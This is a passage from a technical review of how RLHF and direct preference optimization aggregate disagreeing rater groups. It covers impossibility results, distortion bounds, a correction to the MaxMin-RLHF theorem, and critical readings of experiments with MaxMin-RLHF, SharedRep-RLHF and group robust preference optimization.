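A different fitting method can't fully solve the problem if the comparisons are anonymous. In the first example, the data show only that A wins 80% of the time. The same data would come from a population in which 80% value A at 1 and B at 0, while 20% value them the other way round, so that A has the higher average. Any method that picks B for the first population must also pick B for the second, where B is the wrong choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

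That argument assumes raters never make mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with the difference in reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If we take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 100, and add indifferent people until the original raters make up only 1% of the total, the average rewards stay the same but 99% of the choices become coin flips. With larger multipliers, the data become nearly pure noise, whatever the average ranking is. So no method can guarantee better-than-chance results from a number of comparisons that depends only on the average rewards.

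Comparisons also can't determine how to rank answers under some objectives that a developer might prefer to the average. As before, adding a constant to all of one group's rewards for a prompt changes none of that group's choices. Shirali and colleagues consider aggregation rules that use only the groups' rewards for an answer and give the same ranking whatever those constants are. Assuming a large enough range of answers and some mild regularity, they prove that any such rule must be a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant, which excludes the max-min objective.

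In the two-answer example, the worst-off group gets 0 from A and 0.5 from B, so max-min favors B. Adding 1 to both of the minority's values changes no rater's choices, but the minimum becomes 0.6 for A and stays at 0.5 for B, so max-min now favors A. The average still favors B, because both answers' averages rise by 0.2.

Absolute loss avoids this problem because it compares one group's reward under two policies, so the constant cancels. A developer could also make max-min well defined by measuring each group's gain from the reference policy, but that is a choice about fairness that the preference comparisons can't justify. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average because other weighted sums count people unequally, but they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

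If a dataset records which pairs of comparisons came from the same person, developers can estimate how much reward differences vary between raters and partly correct direct preference optimization for that variation. Without this record, no estimator that minimizes a sum of losses, one per comparison, can consistently recover the variation.

This limits a remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, which fits a spread of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected a real disagreement without labels. But it had to assume a particular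 form for the spread, so its estimates are better as a warning than as a measurement of how much groups differ.

If representatives of every group judge every pair, developers can recover the average reward exactly, given enough data. Shirali and colleagues' method does this by keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees. Suppose a panel of four majority raters and one minority rater judges A and B from the first example, with s = 1. The odds that all five choose B, relative to all five choosing A, are exp(1 − 4 × 0.1) = 1.82. The logarithm is 0.6, which is five times B's advantage of 0.12 in average reward. But panels like this agree only about 6% of the time, so the method discards most pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard the disagreements.

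A test of the method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, used three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and the method raised this to 93.9%. For directly trained policies, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The standard reward model was wrong on about a tenth of the pairs, which suggests that the failures in these small examples may be uncommon for some kinds of disagreement. The test didn't measure whether any group ended up worse off.

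Developers can avoid discarding data by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the results. That requires knowing the groups and paying for the extra models.

### How much average reward a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average reward can be lost. They apply the distortion ratio, defined earlier for a single group, to the average utility of all raters. Their bounds are for the worst possible population, with utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited comparisons. In the first example, always giving A has a distortion of 0.60/0.48 = 1.25.

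The bounds depend on the Bradley-Terry temperature, which is the number s used above. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Despite the name, a higher temperature here means less noise.) The central quantity is

K(s) = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

The chance that a rater chooses an answer rises with its advantage in utility along a logistic curve, which is steepest at zero and then flattens. An extra point of utility therefore changes the win rate less when the difference is already large, so win rates don't average across raters as utilities do. They would if the curve were a straight line. K(s) is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and s. It is close to 1 when choices are very noisy and grows roughly as s/2 when they are consistent.

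With no KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most K(s) squared. For large s, its worst case is at least about s. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use a reward model, has a worst-case distortion of exactly K(s).

| Temperature s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, worst case | RLHF, upper bound without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
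| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

No method can do better than K(s) if each rater makes only one comparison. The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. At s = 4.6, suppose 4.5% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.02. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so the data don't reveal which answer is special. With many answers, a method will almost certainly pick a different one, whose average value across raters is about 0.019 instead of 0.045. The same limit applies to RLHF and Nash learning even when raters make more comparisons.

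Nash learning sets up a game between two policies, where each is scored by how often raters prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is to find a policy that no permitted opponent can beat more than half the time. One of those opponents is the policy with the highest average utility, so the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against it. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a bound on average utility by replacing the logistic curve with straight lines, which loosens the bound by a factor of K(s). Their argument for RLHF uses the same replacement twice.

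A better guarantee for the average doesn't necessarily help a minority. In the example with X, Y and Z, Nash learning always gives X, which beats both alternatives and has the highest average. The minority's reward falls from 0.3 to 0, whereas RLHF would have doubled it. A minority can get nothing even with a perfect distortion of 1, as in Case 1. In the two-answer example, Nash learning also gives A, so it does no better than RLHF.

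A KL limit makes the worst case for RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with s. The following example, with s = 5, is similar to their construction. Suppose 97.5% of raters value answers P, Q and R at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 2.5% value Q at 1 and both P and R at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involving P or Q are against R, which usually wins. Q wins slightly more of these comparisons than P (3.1% against 3.0%) because the minority strongly prefers it to R, so Q gets a higher learned reward. The reference policy gives P and Q about equally often and almost never gives R, and the KL limit keeps R rare. Training therefore moves almost all the probability to Q, which has an average utility of 0.025, even though it could have moved that probability to P, which has an average utility of 0.195.

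The distortion is nearly 8, and a similar example with s = 10 gives about 600. The tiny minority benefits while nearly everyone else loses. The distortion has no upper limit if developers choose answer pairs in a sufficiently unbalanced way.

These examples depend on a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference policy gives. Developers often sample the comparisons from a model close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match exactly, and their only lower bound for that case is the one that grows in proportion to s. The exponential bound therefore shows what can happen with mismatched data and is not an estimate of what ordinary training loses.

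### The MaxMin-RLHF lemma

Distortion concerns the whole population, but Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far a pooled policy falls short for one group. A lemma shows that the pooled reward model must differ from the group's own, and a theorem uses that difference to derive the lower bound on the gap between policies. They call the bound an impossibility result and use it to motivate training for the worst-off group.

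The lemma uses these symbols:

- η(u) is group u's share of the comparisons.
- ψ(y, x) is a vector of numbers describing answer y to prompt x. Its length is at most D.
- φ is a vector of weights, and the reward is the inner product of φ and ψ(y, x). The weights φ* fit the pooled comparisons, and φ_u fit group u's comparisons alone.
- Diversity(i, j) is the total variation distance between the choices of groups i and j. For a single pair of answers, it is the difference between the probabilities that the two groups choose the first answer.
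- ε is Diversity(u, j) minus the largest Diversity(k, j) for any group k other than u. Here j is a group chosen for comparison, and the lemma requires ε to be positive, so u must be further from j than any other group is.

The lemma is

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

The proof starts from the pooled choice probabilities, which are an average of the groups' probabilities weighted by η. By the triangle inequality, the distance from u to the pool is at least the distance from u to j minus the distance from j to the pool. The distance from j to the pool is at most the weighted average of j's distances from all the groups. Substituting this bound and collecting the terms for u shows that u's choices differ from the pooled choices by at least ε × (1 − η(u)). Changing the weights by some amount can change a choice probability by at most 4D times that amount, so dividing by 4D gives the lemma.

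With two groups, j is the other group and ε is the distance between them. In the two-answer example at s = 1, the majority chooses A 52.5% of the time, the minority 26.9% and the pool 47.4%. The minority differs from the pool by 20.5 percentage points, which is 0.8 times its 25.6-point difference from the majority. The lemma applies to the majority too, with a factor of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The proof defines the "minority" by how distant its tastes are, so the group doesn't have to be small.

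The lemma assumes that one reward function can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly. This is always possible with two answers. Shirali and colleagues show that with more than two, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models may not match any single Bradley-Terry model. The lemma's proof would then need an extra term for the error in the fit.

### The theorem, and a missing square

The theorem bounds the alignment gap defined earlier. Write F_u(π) for group u's expected reward under policy π minus the KL penalty, π_u for the policy that maximizes F_u, and π_RLHF for the policy trained on the pooled reward. The gap is then F_u(π_u) − F_u(π_RLHF), and the published bound is

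alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64 × β² × L)] × ε × (1 − η(u)) / D²

L is 1/c, where c is a positive lower bound on the probability the policies assign to any answer. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of ΨᵀΨ, where Ψ is the matrix with rows ψ(y, x). λ is small if the weights can change a lot with little effect on the rewards.

The proof goes from policies back to reward weights:

1. The objective curves downward around its maximum, so the gap is at least half the squared distance between π_RLHF and π_u.
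2. Because no probability is below c, a difference between the logarithms of the probabilities implies a difference between the probabilities themselves.
3. Each policy's log probabilities contain its reward divided by β, so the squared difference between the rewards enters the bound with a factor of 1/β².
4. The squared difference between the rewards is at least λ times ‖φ* − φ_u‖².
5. The lemma gives a lower bound on ‖φ* − φ_u‖.

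The last step contains an error. The inequality before it has ‖φ* − φ_u‖², so the whole of the lemma's right-hand side needs squaring. The appendix squares 4D, which becomes 16D², but leaves ε × (1 − η(u)) as it was. With the substitution done correctly, the bound is

alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64 × β² × L)] × ε² × (1 − η(u))² / D²

Both ε and 1 − η(u) are at most 1, so squaring them makes the bound weaker. In the two-answer example at s = 1, squaring lowers the bound from 0.205 to 0.042.

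The unsquared version can't be right in general, because a small move away from a maximum lowers the value by an amount proportional to the square of the move. Suppose two equally large groups judge two answers that the reference policy gives equally often. One group is indifferent, and the other values the first answer 0.01 more than the second. With β = 1 and features of +½ and −½, the indifferent group's gap is about 0.000003, but the published formula would require it to be at least 0.00002.

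Some earlier steps also need repair. The curvature in step 1 should be β, since β multiplies the KL term, but the proof sets it to 1. Step 2 should produce L² instead of L. Step 3 leaves out the constants that make each policy's probabilities sum to one, so it can mistake a harmless shift in all the rewards for a real difference. These errors affect how large a gap the theorem can guarantee. They don't affect its basic conclusion, because the alignment gap has an exact form:

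alignment gap = β × KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_u)

This is positive whenever the pooled policy differs from the group's own best policy.

The same formula holds for any other policy in place of π_RLHF. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can bring both gaps to zero, whether it is trained on pooled rewards, on the max-min objective or in some other way. The theorem therefore shows how far a group falls short of its own best policy, and any compromise produces such a shortfall. It doesn't establish an absolute loss.

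A group can gain from training while its alignment gap is positive. In the two-answer example at s = 1, the learned reward favors B, as the minority does. Training with β = 1 raises the probability of B from 50% to 52.6%, and the minority's reward rises from 0.50 to 0.526. A policy trained only for the minority would give B 73.1% of the time, so the alignment gap is 0.095. With features of +½ and −½, the lower bound on the gap, with the square restored, is less than 0.0004.

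## Experiments with simulated rater groups: MaxMin-RLHF

The theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* establishes only a shortfall. Some of the paper's experiments can show an absolute loss, because they compare the trained model with the same model before preference training. The paper also tests a remedy that sorts raters into groups with similar tastes, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy for whichever group is currently worst off.

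### Sorting the raters

Developers seldom know which raters share tastes. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues needs no group labels, but it does need a record of which comparisons came from the same person. It also needs a number of groups, which the developers choose in advance, and a starting reward model for each group. It then repeats two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization:

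1. For each rater and each reward model, multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to the rater's actual choices. Put the rater in the group whose model gives the highest product.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the comparisons from the raters now in that group.

The assignment is "hard", meaning each rater belongs entirely to one group rather than, say, 70% to one and 30% to another. The steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

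The record of who made each comparison matters because small differences in fit multiply across a rater's comparisons. Suppose one reward model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 60% and the other gives each 50%. A single choice is only 1.2 times as likely under the first model, which is weak evidence of the rater's group. After 20 comparisons, the rater's choices taken together are 38 times as likely under the first model.

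### Training for the worst-off group

With a reward function r_u for each group u, the max-min objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

(lowest expected r_u of π's answers, across the groups) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm calculates each group's expected reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise the lowest of these rewards. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

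In Case 1 from the theory section, for example, the majority values three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, the minority values them at 0, 0.8 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time. The minority's average value starts at 0.40 and the majority's at 0.50, so the first updates favor the minority. These updates slightly lower the majority's average, and when both groups reach about 0.46, the updates begin to alternate between them. With β close to zero, the policy eventually gives the first answer 23% of the time and the second 77%, which is worth 0.62 to each group. Training on the average reward would have given the majority 1 and the minority 0.

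Chakraborty and colleagues point out that max-min can also be described as training against the least favorable weighting of the groups, since that weighting puts all the weight on the group the policy serves worst. Max-min therefore doesn't weight groups by how many comparisons they supplied, but it does depend on how developers divide raters into groups and on whether rewards are comparable across groups.

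The algorithm as written compares raw scores from separate reward models, but as described earlier, raters' choices don't determine the zero point of a group's rewards. If the minority's model in Case 1 happened to score every answer one point higher, the max-min policy would always give the first answer, which is worth nothing to the minority.

Even when rewards are comparable across groups, max-min protects only the lowest group reward. The reference policy is always an option and has no KL penalty, so the lowest group reward under the best max-min policy is at least as high as it was under the reference policy. A group that started well above the others can still end up with a lower reward than before. If developers instead measured each group's reward as its gain over the reference policy, the smallest gain could not be negative, so no group would lose. Both guarantees assume accurate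 reward models and perfect optimization.

### Movie reviews with GPT-2

The small experiment uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the movie reviews described at the start. Simulated raters who want positive sentiment supply 80% of the data, and raters who want brevity supply the other 20%. After pooled training, the model wrote highly positive text, but Chakraborty and colleagues report that it "completely ignores the requirement of conciseness".

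If the trained model writes longer text than the reference policy, a minority that cares only about brevity is worse off than before training. The paper plots the distributions of sentiment and length scores before and after training, and the caption says that the trained model "generates longer sentences", a phrase that doesn't specify what they are longer than. Elsewhere the paper describes the text as wordier than desired, which could be true even if training had not changed its length. The paper's wording therefore shows only that the minority fell short of what it wanted, not that training left it worse off. The paper presents the same plots for MaxMin-RLHF as the success case, with text that is both positive and concise.

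### Opposed instructions with Tulu2-7B

The larger experiment has a clearer baseline. It starts from Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions. GPT-4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, plays the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues gave it one of six instructions, arranged in three opposed pairs:

| Dataset | Group A (the majority) prefers | Group B (the minority) prefers |
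|---|---|---|
| P1 | answers an elementary school student can easily understand | answers only a PhD student in the field could understand |
| P2 | concise answers | very informative answers with all the background |
| P3 | friendly, witty answers | unfriendly answers |

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The sorting procedure put every user in the right group after four rounds on all three datasets. This was an easy test, because there were two groups, the procedure was set to find two, and everyone in a group followed the same instruction.

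To test the effect of pooling, the researchers fitted a single reward model to P1 at several ratios of majority to minority users and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column here is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of users.

| Ratio | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
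| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Most of the drop in accuracy occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, even though the minority still supplies a third of the data at 2:1. This is roughly what the theory predicts. When two groups consistently want opposite things, the learned reward matches the preferences of whichever group supplies more comparisons, and a larger majority only makes those preferences stronger in the reward.

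A developer who tested the model on a sample with the same mix of raters would see almost no change in accuracy. Weighted by each group's share, it is 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1. The paper's own total falls from 68.6% to 56.8%, but only because it weights the two groups equally.

### Win rates against the model before training

The researchers next trained policies on the pooled reward models and had them answer 50 prompts from the evaluation set of Koala, an academic chatbot. GPT-4, again following each group's instruction, chose between the trained model's answer and the original Tulu2-7B's. A group's win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer, so a rate below 50% means the group usually preferred the original model.

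| Dataset | Ratio | Majority's win rate | Minority's win rate | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 53.2% |
| P1 | 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| P1 | 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| P2 | 2:1 | 55.6% | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| P2 | 6:1 | 52.1% | 49.4% | 51.7% |
| P2 | 10:1 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 53.2% |
| P3 | 2:1 | 55.6% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| P3 | 6:1 | 58.1% | 46.7% | 56.4% |
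| P3 | 10:1 | 56.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |

All nine majority figures are above 50%, but eight of the nine minority figures are below it, which is the paper's evidence of absolute loss. On P3 at 10:1, a random rater from the training population would prefer the trained model 55% of the time, while the minority would prefer it only 45%.

The share-weighted averages are not in the paper, which weights the two groups equally. Equal weighting gives the three models trained at 10:1 scores of 50.1%, 50.0% and 50.5%, which makes preference training look as if it achieved nothing. Weighting by share matches what pooled training responds to. It also shows the pattern more clearly, because every overall figure is above 50% even though the minority usually loses.

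The individual rates are too noisy to carry much weight. With 50 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the lowest minority figure, 44%, is only 6 points below even. (The 7 points are approximate. Many of the published rates are not multiples of 2%, so GPT-4 can't have made exactly 50 scored judgments each time.)

The pattern across the table is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the nine minority rates aren't independent. If they were, and the true rate were always 50%, eight or more would fall below 50% only about 2% of the time. But all nine come from the same 50 prompts, and presumably from the same answers by the original model, so a few unusual prompts could push several rates down together. The losses are also small. The nine rates average 47.2%, and even if they were independent, that average would have a standard error of 2.4 points.

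The evidence is stronger for a gap between the groups than for an absolute loss to the minority. The majority's win rate is higher in all nine cases, by 8 points on average. When the groups are the same size (1:1), the average gap is 2 points and all six win rates are above 50%, so pooled training seems to have helped both groups, evidently through some changes to the answers that both liked despite their opposed instructions.

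Chakraborty and colleagues say that the minority does worse as its share shrinks. That holds on P2 and P3, but on P1 the minority's rate is lowest at 2:1, which gives it the largest share of the three ratios.

Other features of the design limit what we can learn about people from the win rates. GPT-4 both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so the trained model could have learned to please GPT-4's version of a friendly reader, and any quirk in that version would have gone unnoticed. The instructions are also more sharply opposed than most real disagreements, since few people want an unfriendly chatbot.

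A win rate also differs from a group reward because it measures how often a group prefers the new answers, but not how strongly. If a minority slightly preferred the old answers in 55% of comparisons and strongly preferred the new ones in the rest, its win rate would be 45% even though its reward had risen.

The paper doesn't tabulate the learned reward before and after training. PPO maximizes this reward, so it very likely rose while the minority reward fell, but the rise is an inference.

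### What max-min training achieved

MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model for both groups on every dataset. The table sets its win rates beside those of pooled training at 1:1.

| Dataset | MaxMin, group A | MaxMin, group B | Pooled 1:1, group A | Pooled 1:1, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| P2 | 54.5% | 56.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% | 55.6% | 55.9% | 52.6% |

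Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method improves the minority's win rate by over 33% without compromising the majority. That figure matches the most favorable comparison, P1 at 10:1, where the minority's rate rises 15 percentage points, from 45.1% to 60.0%, a relative gain of 33%. The corresponding relative gains on P2 and P3 are 22% and 23%.

Even these comparisons may overstate the method's benefit. The results list one MaxMin policy per dataset without giving its ratio, while the setup describes sorting 60 training users, half from each group. If the MaxMin policies were trained on those users, each learned from 30 minority users, while the pooled policies at 10:1 learned from far fewer. Part of the difference would then come from the data rather than the objective. The fair comparison would be with pooled training at 1:1, where the minority's advantage under MaxMin is 8 points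 on P1, 2 on P2 and 3 on P3, all within the noise of 50 prompts.

The majority also lost nothing under MaxMin, which is a little odd. When groups want opposite things, helping one should usually hurt the other, yet group A's rates are higher with MaxMin than with pooled training at both 1:1 and 10:1. This could be due to chance or to cleaner reward models, since a model fitted to one group doesn't have to reconcile contradictory choices.

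### When the worst-off group supplies little data

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so a small group's model learns only from that group's comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested the case where the group that max-min is meant to protect also has the least data. They repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority's share was at least roughly 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that developers already know each rater's group, so sorting errors can't explain these results.

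The problem is that a small group's reward weights are hard to estimate accurately. With N_u comparisons from group u, the usual bound on the error in that group's weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_u. A group that supplies 1% of the data therefore has a bound about ten times as wide as it would if it supplied all the data. Max-min then makes the problem worse by optimizing hard against the least reliable reward model.

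As a remedy, Mukherjee and colleagues propose SharedRep-RLHF, which keeps the max-min objective but changes the reward model. A layer shared by all groups turns each answer into a few trait scores, which might correspond to brevity or correctness, for example. Each group's reward is a weighted average of those scores, with its own weights. Everyone's comparisons help the model learn to measure the traits, so a small group's comparisons are mainly needed to determine how much that group cares about each one.

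This should help most where tastes overlap. In the version of the movie-review task whose results the paper tabulates, the majority cares only about brevity, while the minority's reward is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. (In the original experiment, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted brevity.) The model can learn to recognize brevity from the majority's data, but not positive sentiment, which is most of what the minority wants. Opposed groups like those in the Tulu2-7B experiment would presumably benefit less. The paper's formal model doesn't allow negative weights, so "answers a child can follow" and "answers only a PhD student can follow" would need to be separate traits, and the second would have to be learned from the minority's data.

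The other main task uses grade-school math problems. Both groups give correctness 20% of the weight. The majority gives the other 80% to brevity, and the minority to a step-by-step, Socratic style. Both tasks use formulas to simulate the raters, so the researchers knew the true rewards and could also train a max-min policy on them as an upper bound. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
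|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max-min policy trained on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

These numbers measure the shortfall from what max-min would achieve with perfect knowledge of the rewards. They can't show whether preference training left the minority worse off, because the comparison leaves out the model before that training. The paper's win rates have the same limitation, since the opponent is the policy trained on the true rewards. On the math task with a 5% minority share, MaxMin's answers beat that policy's for the minority 5% of the time, and SharedRep's beat them 25% of the time. This is the paper's largest difference in the minority's win rate.

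On the movie reviews, the shared layer helped the minority whatever its share of the data, and helped most when that share was 1%. The majority did badly under MaxMin-RLHF too. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the majority scored 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 0.693 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.848 under the policy trained on the true rewards. The majority supplied the other 99%, so a lack of data about its tastes can't explain its low score. A poor estimate of the minority's reward may have led the policy to produce text that neither group wanted.

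The math results are less consistent. MaxMin-RLHF did better than SharedRep for the minority once the minority's share of the data reached 15%. Mukherjee and colleagues say that this came at the majority's expense, but at 15% MaxMin also scored slightly higher for the majority, 0.538 against 0.530. MaxMin's minority score is higher when the minority supplies 1% of the data than when it supplies 5%, and SharedRep's falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share grows. The reported margins of error are around 0.003, far too small to explain these swings, so they probably leave out variation between training runs. If each share was tested with only one run, the results are weak evidence about where one method overtakes the other.

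Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for the shared model that depends on the size of the whole dataset and applies to every group, however few comparisons it supplied. This bound cannot hold without a further condition, because a group that supplied no comparisons would have completely undetermined weights, no matter how much data came from everyone else. Sharing reduces the number of weights to estimate for a small group, but the group must still supply enough comparisons to estimate them.

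Their result on how much data max-min training needs relies on the claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy spreads its probability most widely over answers. This claim is also doubtful, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy. The claim would need a rule that fixes the zero point of each group's rewards, which the original algorithm also lacks.

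A smaller test used dialogues from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave harmlessness 70% of the weight. In this test, the majority had the lower scores. With a 1% minority, switching from MaxMin-RLHF to SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. If those scores are comparable between groups, SharedRep-RLHF left the worst-off group further behind, which max-min training is supposed to prevent.

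## Experiments with survey answers: group robust preference optimization

MaxMin-RLHF has to compare scores from separate reward models, even though the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by not using reward models. Their method, group robust preference optimization, changes direct preference optimization so that training concentrates on the group whose choices the policy predicts worst. They tested it on simulated groups and then on survey answers from real people in five countries.

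The developers must know which group each comparison came from. They also add the group to the prompt to indicate whose preferences the model should follow.

### The worst-group objective

For a single comparison, let h be how far training has moved the policy toward the preferred answer. It is the logarithm of the preferred answer's odds against the rejected one under the trained policy, minus the same logarithm under the reference policy. Direct preference optimization penalizes each comparison by

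−log[1 / (1 + exp(−βh))]

A group's *fitting loss* is the average penalty over its comparisons. It measures prediction error, so lower is better, and it is unrelated to the absolute loss of a group that ends up worse off.

Ordinary training minimizes the average over all comparisons, which gives large groups more weight. Ramesh and colleagues instead look for the policy π that minimizes the largest fitting loss, written L_g for group g:

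min over π of [max over groups g of L_g(π)] = min over π of [max over weights α of Σ α_g × L_g(π)]

The weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the least favorable weighting puts all the weight on one group, as in max-min training. The right-hand side describes a game in which one player picks the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other picks the weights to raise it.

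Fitting losses have no zero-point problem, because they depend only on the groups' choices. All groups also start with the same loss, log 2 (about 0.69), because h is zero under the reference policy.

But a high fitting loss doesn't always mean that the policy could serve a group better. If a group splits 60/40 over a pair of answers, even a perfect prediction of that split leaves a loss of 0.67. For a group that splits 95/5, the minimum is 0.20. If the first group were at its minimum and the second group's loss were 0.5, robust training would put its weight on the first group, whose loss can't fall any further, even though the second group's loss could still fall by 0.30.

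### How the weights change

The algorithm draws one comparison at a time from the pooled data, so larger groups come up more often. It multiplies the weight of the group it has drawn by

exp(η × (N / N_g) × loss on that comparison)

Here η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the policy, multiplying the update by both the group's new weight and N/N_g.

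Suppose the majority supplies 80% of the data and has a loss of 0.4 on every comparison, while the minority supplies 20% and has a loss of 0.9. Both weights start at 0.5, and η is 0.1. A majority draw multiplies the majority's weight by exp(0.1 × 1.25 × 0.4) = 1.05. A minority draw multiplies the minority's weight by exp(0.1 × 5 × 0.9) = 1.57. Five typical draws, four from the majority and one from the minority, give

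- majority: 0.5 × exp(4 × 0.05) = 0.611, which rescales to 0.44
- minority: 0.5 × exp(0.45) = 0.784, which rescales to 0.56

The factor N/N_g cancels the effect of group size, so on average only the losses determine how the weights change. If the losses did not change over 50 draws, the minority's weight would reach 0.92. But the extra weight should lower the minority's loss, and the weights settle if the two losses become equal.

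Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the worst group's loss is within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the lowest possible value. The proof applies when training changes only the model's last layer. The bound also grows with the square root of N/N_g for the smallest group, so the guarantee is weaker when that group is very small. With two groups, reaching the same bound takes 50 times as many steps when the smaller group is 1% of the total as when the groups are equal in size.

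Attention to the worst-fitted group can cost the others, so the paper also offers a compromise:

(1 − χ) × (average loss, with fixed group weights) + χ × (largest loss)

With losses of 0.4 and 0.9, equal fixed weights and χ at 0.5, this comes to 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.775. The worst group's weight can't go above 0.75, so the other group's weight is always at least 0.25. In a simulation, raising χ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss. The paper leaves open how to choose χ.

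A survey of alignment methods, *RLHF* (2025), reports that the method narrowed the gap between groups by 34% on a benchmark called Open-Opinions without lowering the average win rate. Ramesh and colleagues mention neither the benchmark nor the figure in their paper, and they warn that such methods often lower average performance.

### What naming the group changes

Identifying the group to the policy removes the conflict that comes from giving everyone the same answers. In Case 1, a policy given the group label could give the majority its favorite answer, worth 1, and the minority its favorite, worth 0.8. Pooled training without group labels gave the two groups 1 and 0, and max-min gave each 0.62.

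Ramesh and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the prompt includes the group, maximizing the lowest group reward (minus the KL penalty) has the same solution as ordinary reward maximization. The policy responds separately to each group's prompts, so it can match every group's best policy and bring all the alignment gaps to zero at once.

The same reasoning applies to fitting losses. A policy flexible enough to fit every group perfectly would reach the same result whatever the group weights. The weights matter in practice because groups share the model's parameters, and a change that improves predictions for one group may worsen them for another. So when the prompt names the group, robust training is a remedy for uneven learning. We can learn little from this case about groups that must all receive the same answer.

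### Simulated groups that differ in size or difficulty

The synthetic experiments have two groups, eight possible answers and 300 comparisons. Four numerical features describe each answer to a given prompt, and the policy is a set of four weights on those features. There are three scenarios:

- The groups supply 20% and 80% of the data but compare similar kinds of pairs.
- The groups are the same size, but one compares answers that are far apart and the other compares neighboring answers, which are harder to tell apart.
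- The groups differ in both ways.

Ramesh and colleagues compared robust training with ordinary training and with reweighting by size, which counts each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size. Averaged over 20 random seeds, robust training had the lowest worst-group fitting loss in all three scenarios.

Reweighting by size came close to the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large, it had no effect because they already had equal weight. In the worked example above, it would keep both weights at 0.5 even if the losses stayed at 0.4 and 0.9. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, it corrected the imbalance in the data but still fit the harder group poorly.

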